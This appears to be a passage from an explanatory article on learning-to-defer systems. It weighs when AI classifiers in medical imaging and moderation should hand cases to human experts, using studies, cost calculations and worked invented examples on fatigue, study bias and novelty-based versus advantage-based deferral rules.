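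Whether to show the guess depends on how often the model is right on the cases it hands over. In the camera study, for people who weren't told about the deferral, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If the model is right on a share *a* of the pictures, showing the prediction helps when

5.1*a* > 8.7(1 − *a*)

which requires *a* to be above 63%. The model was right on 57.7% of the pictures it deferred, so it should have kept its guess to itself. The kidney AI was presumably right often enough to be worth showing. A general-purpose system that has flagged a case as unlike anything in its training data has less claim to be believed, and the doctor may have no good way to judge its advice.

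### Losing practice and getting tired

Deferral also changes experts' work. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would cut a month's work from about 109,000 pictures to 1,000, and from 302 hours to about 3. The people who remained would see almost only difficult pictures, with too few easy ones to keep a sense of what is normal.

A 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies raised the concern that doctors lose skill once they are used to working with AI. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. If patients in both periods were equally likely to have such growths, doctors missed them in 6 more patients per 100 afterwards, which is more than the break-even advantage used here. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the workload could have caused some or all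 of the fall. The doctors also worked alongside AI, whereas a deferral system would take most cases away from them, which could have a larger or smaller effect on their skill.

Tiredness lowers accuracy faster, as in the mammography figures described earlier. Mou and colleagues found nine people labelling small photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks. Long queues may also lead people to hurry, and hurrying lowered accuracy more for objects in unusual positions than for those in ordinary ones.

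Mou and colleagues propose a system that adjusts to such changes. At time *t*, it should defer a case *x* when

*P*ₜ(expert right | *x*) ≥ the model's probability for its own best answer

An expert's accuracy can change over time, and so can the benefit of handing them a case. In an invented example, the model is 78% sure of an answer, and the radiologist gets 85% of such cases right at eight in the morning but 74% at noon. Handing the case over raises the chance of a right answer by 7 percentage points at eight and lowers it by 4 at noon. One system estimates the expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in simulations, including one in which a radiologist's accuracy drifted over a working week. Other work from 2026 models the expert's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled.

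Both sides of this rule are hard to estimate for novel cases, as they are for any system that learns to defer. This system also gets data on the expert only from the cases it hands over. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered.

Inserting cases with known answers would solve part of this problem. Evans and colleagues, who hid such cases in the normal workload, suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine quality check. A hospital could do the same in its deferral queue and run the model on the same cases to measure the human advantage under real working conditions. As with the private test set described earlier, a precise answer would take far more than 100 cases. The hospital would also need convincing records for fictitious patients and a way to keep the resulting reports out of the real files.

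## Why the studies disagree, and which cases to hand over

The comparisons so far differ in the kind of novelty they tested, who took part and what the participants could see. In the last column of the table, "up" means people's performance improved relative to the model's as cases became less familiar, even if it was still worse.

| Novel cases | People | What they saw | Who did better on the novel cases | Human lead as novelty increased |
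|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted everyday photographs, 2018 | Students | Each picture for 0.2 seconds | People | Up |
| Invented distortions, 2025 | Students | Each picture for 2.5 seconds | Best classifiers, though people beat an older one | Not measured |
| New photographs of familiar categories | Five trained researchers | Each picture for as long as they liked, plus a guide | People, over the models of 2020 | Up |
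| Objects at odd angles | 24 participants | Each picture for as long as they liked | People, but only narrowly over the best model | Up |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | Radiologists | One view, no history | Models, slightly | Down, perhaps by chance |
| Blurred mammograms | Radiologists | The same blurred images | No direct comparison | Up for soft tissue lesions, mixed for calcium specks |
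| American mammograms, British-trained system | Radiologists at work | What they had in the clinic | System | Down, but with different readers |
| UCLA mammograms, DREAM algorithms | Radiologists at work | What they had in the clinic | Radiologists, by a wide margin | Up slightly |
| Skin lesions from new clinics | Expert readers | Images | Best algorithms, slightly | Up |
| Skin diseases missing from the model's list | Dermatologists | Images | Dermatologists, by 25 points | Up |
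| Rare diseases in children (DxGPT) | Hospital clinicians | Written cases | About level | Down |
| Rare diseases (DeepRare) | Five specialists | Symptom terms, plus search engines | DeepRare | Not measured |
| Difficult scans, 2025 | Radiologists | Images, no history | Radiologists, by a wide margin | Not measured |
| Games without instructions, 2026 | Members of the public | The same screen as the model | People in March, the best model by September | Not measured |
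| Defendants younger than those in the training data | Online recruits | A list of facts | About level | Up |

Eleven comparisons measured how people's performance relative to the model changed when the inputs were novel. People gained on the model in seven, lost ground in three and did both in one. Novelty-triggered deferral assumes that people gain, which was true more often than not. But people can gain ground and still be the wrong choice, as the experts were on skin lesions from new clinics. The radiologists at UCLA also gained a little, but radiologists were already the better choice on familiar mammograms.

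In four comparisons, people tied or trailed AI models on familiar inputs but led on novel ones by enough to justify handing those over. Three of the comparisons used photographs or models of everyday objects, and newer AI models have closed much of the gap in each. The human lead in the fourth, on skin diseases missing from the AI model's list of possible answers, should last longer, because a newer model with the same list couldn't choose the right answer either.

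Where people did worse relative to the model on novel inputs, the reasons probably differ between studies. Rare childhood diseases were unfamiliar to both the clinicians and the model. In the two comparisons across hospitals and countries, different readers judged the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which could account for some of the change.

### Choices that tilt the comparison

Several common study design choices make people look worse than they would in practice. People lost their lead over GPT-4o on rotated objects when they saw the images only very briefly. The six physicians who judged patients' own skin photographs had at most three years of experience. In the Severance study, dermatologists who saw only photographs did worse than the algorithm, while physicians who had examined the patients did better than it.

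A study that shows doctors only the image, without the patient's records, is still a fair test for a hospital that plans to forward only the flagged image. Its results would mislead a hospital that plans to call the patient in.

Hand-picked cases can favour either people or models, depending on whose failures were used to pick them. Suppose a person and a model are each wrong on 20% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. The person then leads by 80 points on the cases the model gets wrong, and the model leads by as much on the cases the person gets wrong. Real studies select less drastically, but the rotated objects included many that another network had failed on, which favoured people. Unsolved rare diseases are cases that specialists have failed on, which favours the model.

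Comparing the best person with the best model mixes luck with skill. Suppose five readers are equally good, and each gets 80% of cases right in the long run. If each judges 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, the best of the five will score about 85% on average. Those 5 extra points come from chance alone, and they equal the whole break-even advantage in the earlier examples. Picking the best of several models inflates its score in the same way. A hospital can avoid this by choosing its model on one set of cases and measuring the human advantage on another.

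Comparisons overstate human performance when people see cleaner inputs than the model does. In the test with phone photographs of chest X-rays, the model read the photographs, but the radiologists had read the original images. Research on deferral has a similar mismatch.

### Deferral experiments that leave out human error

To test a deferral method, researchers need answers from both a model and people on the same cases. Many use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, because people have already labelled its test pictures. About 2,700 online workers did this for a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

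*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which only the model receives noisy pictures, takes its clean-picture answers from CIFAR-10H. The researchers divide the workers' answers among three simulated experts and weaken each expert by making it reliable on only four of the ten categories. Each is right about 44% of the time overall. If the experts guess at random on the other six categories, they must be right about 95% of the time on their own four, however noisy the model's picture is.

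The learned policy handed over about 95% of the pictures and got 65.2% of all pictures right. Multiplying each expert's share of the pictures by that expert's accuracy gives about 64 of those 65.2 points, so nearly all the right answers came from people who had seen clean pictures. The noise was fairly mild, so it might not have reduced people's accuracy much if they had seen it, but the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and have little detail to lose.

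Other deferral experiments leave out human error in different ways:

- Mou and colleagues simulate an expert whose accuracy changes over time, following the records of real CIFAR-10H workers, but the pictures stay ordinary.
- *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses invented experts who are always right on eight of ten categories, a setting that its researchers say makes deferral "both meaningful and beneficial".
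- *Plex* (2022), a study of large pretrained models, sends uncertain cases to an "oracle" that knows the right answer and stands in for human experts.
- Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, score models for detecting diabetic eye disease only on the images they keep, so a doctor's mistake on a handed-over image doesn't count.

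The effect of assuming a perfect human is easy to calculate. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) makes this assumption about a moderator of online comments. It defines review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on all comments, α the share that the moderator reviews and *R* the review efficiency. With a perfect moderator, the combined accuracy is

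*A* + α*R*

If the moderator errs on a share *h* of the reviewed comments, it becomes

*A* + α(*R* − *h*)

Since *R* is the model's error rate on the reviewed comments, *R* − *h* is the human advantage. Suppose the model is right on 90% of all comments and hands over 5% of them, and that it would be wrong on 30% of those it hands over. A perfect moderator raises the combined accuracy to 91.5%. A moderator who is wrong on 32% of the reviewed comments, like the expert in version B of the first example, lowers it to 89.9%.

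Assuming a perfect moderator can change which detector looks better. Suppose the model gets 40% of the first detector's flagged cases wrong and 30% of the second's. With a perfect moderator, the first detector looks better. But if people get 35% of the first detector's cases wrong and 10% of the second's, the human advantage is 5 percentage points for the first and 20 for the second.

### A detector picks its own cases

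People's average lead on a novel dataset can mislead even when people and models judge the same inputs, because the system hands over only the cases its detector flags. Suppose a dataset contains 100 slightly odd images, on which people lead by 12 points, and 100 ruined ones, on which people and models can only guess. The average lead is 6 points, just enough to justify handing over at the costs used earlier. But a detector might flag only the ruined images, because they are the strangest, and people have no lead on those.

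A detector may also flag cases that the model gets right. Band and colleagues trained models to judge from retinal photographs whether disease threatened a patient's sight. The training photographs showed at most moderate disease, and the test photographs showed severe disease. Severe disease has many of the same signs as moderate disease, only stronger, so the researchers expect a good model to classify the test photographs correctly but with less certainty. Some severe cases have new features, such as bleeding into the eye. But for many of the others, using a novelty threshold would mean paying a doctor to confirm an answer that the model already had right.

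### A novelty threshold against an estimated advantage

Mozannar and Sontag base the decision to hand over a case on the error rates of both the model and the expert instead of on novelty. Even an ordinary-looking case therefore goes to the expert if the expert's advantage in accuracy outweighs the downside of handing it over.

In this invented example, a clinic receives 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. The costs are the same as before ($400 per error and $20 per judgement), so the expert needs a 5-point lead.

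| Photographs | Number | Novelty score | Model's errors | Expert's errors | Human advantage | Novelty rule | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures from a new camera | 100 | High | 10 | 12 | −2 points | Hand over | Keep |
| Pictures ruined by blur | 40 | High | 20 | 20 | 0 points | Hand over | Keep |
| Diseases missing from the model's list | 20 | High | 20 | 15 | +25 points | Hand over | Hand over |
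| Moles next to surgical scars | 40 | Low | 12 | 6 | +15 points | Keep | Hand over |
| Ordinary lesions | 800 | Low | 40 | 64 | −3 points | Keep | Keep |

Handing over the 160 pictures with high novelty scores costs $3,200 and prevents only three errors, worth $1,200, so the clinic loses $2,000. Under the advantage rule, the clinic hands over 60 pictures for $1,200 and prevents 11 errors, worth $4,400, so it gains $3,200. The human advantage averages about 2 points across the 160 novel pictures, which doesn't show the 25-point advantage on the missing diseases.

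The advantage rule does well here because it uses the true error rates. In practice, Mozannar and Sontag's method has to learn from past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer, and it assumes that future cases will resemble them. No such records exist for a disease the clinic has never seen. The system might apply the usual error rates of 5% and 8% and keep all 20 pictures of missing diseases, which would reduce the gain by $1,600. It might also overestimate the model's errors on the new camera and hand over all 100 of those pictures, at a loss of $2,800. With both mistakes, the clinic loses $1,200 overall.

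In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) combined learned deferral with the model's uncertainty. In one task, the model gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence, so uncertainty alone could not identify which patients to hand over. The combined method still raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 17%.

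In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, learned deferral did worse on noisy retinal photographs. One learned method kept handing over images that the model had classified correctly, while two of the methods based on uncertainty alone still worked as intended. Even on familiar images, the same learned method mostly handed over images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. The study is only a partial test of Mozannar and Sontag's rule, because it set a penalty for deferring and did not measure how well experts read the images.

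The estimates can also go wrong when a different expert comes on duty. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that a system trained on one doctor's answers may send another doctor the wrong cases. Their method estimates a new expert's ability from a small set of labelled examples, and one version gives more weight to the examples most like the current case. This helps with a new doctor, but if the set contains no examples of a new disease, the method has little evidence of how well that doctor would recognise it.

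Joint training can increase the expert's advantage over the model. Mozannar and Sontag's method can give more weight to cases the expert gets wrong and less to those the expert handles well. This makes sense if the model can't learn everything, but it means the expert's lead on the latter is partly a result of the training. A model trained on all cases might have needed to hand over fewer.

A clinic can fill the gap in its records by having an expert and the model both judge a sample of each new kind of case. For diseases that the model can't name, an expert who is right on 25% of 50 cases has a lead of 25 points, give or take about 12, which is clearly above the 5-point threshold. A small sample is enough when the lead is that large, but a lead close to the threshold needs a far larger one. The clinic also has to sort cases into kinds, which it can't do from a novelty score alone.

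### Deferring for reasons other than accuracy

A doctor who reads an image no better than the model may still be able to order a test that settles the question. The gain then comes from the new information, as it did when DeepRare received genetic data. Pugnana and colleagues derive a rule for choosing cases when expert time is limited. If experts have time for only 10% of cases, the system should consult them on the 10% where their information is expected to reduce the loss most, which aren't necessarily the strangest cases.

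The need for more information is a good reason to involve a person if getting it requires a physical examination, a judgement about risk to the patient or a doctor's authority. It is a weak reason for many other requests, because software can ask for a sharper photograph and Microsoft's diagnostic system already chooses tests in written cases.

A model is bound to be wrong when the correct answer isn't on its list, so handing over such cases is an argument about accuracy, though it is sometimes treated as a separate reason. The argument works only if the detector finds these cases and the expert recognises them, and in the skin-lesion contest both detectors and experts often failed. An expert who can't name the disease may still help by ruling out the model's answer, for instance if that prevents an unnecessary operation. A clinic could also try a general-purpose model, which has no fixed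 list, before calling an expert, but in 2025 such models were still far behind radiologists on difficult scans.

Accountability is a different kind of reason to hand over a case. A patient or defendant may want a person who can explain a decision, hear an objection and answer for a mistake. Pugnana and colleagues mention a lack of accountability as one reason full automation may be undesirable. But people harmed by a mistake in a familiar case have the same claim to an explanation. Accountability therefore supports making someone responsible for the whole system, or giving anyone affected a right to human review, rather than handing over novel cases in particular.

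In version B of the first example, handing over 1,000 cases added 20 errors and cost $28,000 in total. An institution may decide that having a doctor answer for each decision is worth that much, but it should not describe the policy as a way to reduce errors. A doctor's signature also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more on unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate. Reviewers who see the model's answer and mostly accept it take on the blame but prevent few mistakes.

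Experts' answers can also be used to retrain the model, which may justify paying for them even if the experts are no more accurate than the model today. Suppose labelling 500 pictures costs $10,000, and retraining on them lowers the model's error rate on similar pictures by 10 percentage points. If each error costs $400, retraining saves an average of $40 on each later picture of that kind, so the labels pay for themselves after 250 more of them, but recover none of their cost if no more arrive.

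The labels have to be right, however. Dermatologists recognised only about a quarter of the skin diseases missing from the list as outside it, so training on their answers would have taught a model many of their mistakes. A biopsy or later follow-up would give better labels. When experts do supply the labels, recording their disagreements helps. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) trained networks on how people's answers were spread across the categories instead of on a single right answer. This raised every network's accuracy on every test set, including pictures increasingly unlike the training data.

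Experts can provide labels without taking over the decision. The model can answer immediately, and an expert can label a sample of the cases later, with more time and better information. The sample should include cases with low novelty scores. If the system learns about its expert only from the cases it hands over, as Mou and colleagues assume, a clinic that uses a novelty threshold may never discover that its dermatologist is better than the model at assessing moles next to scars.
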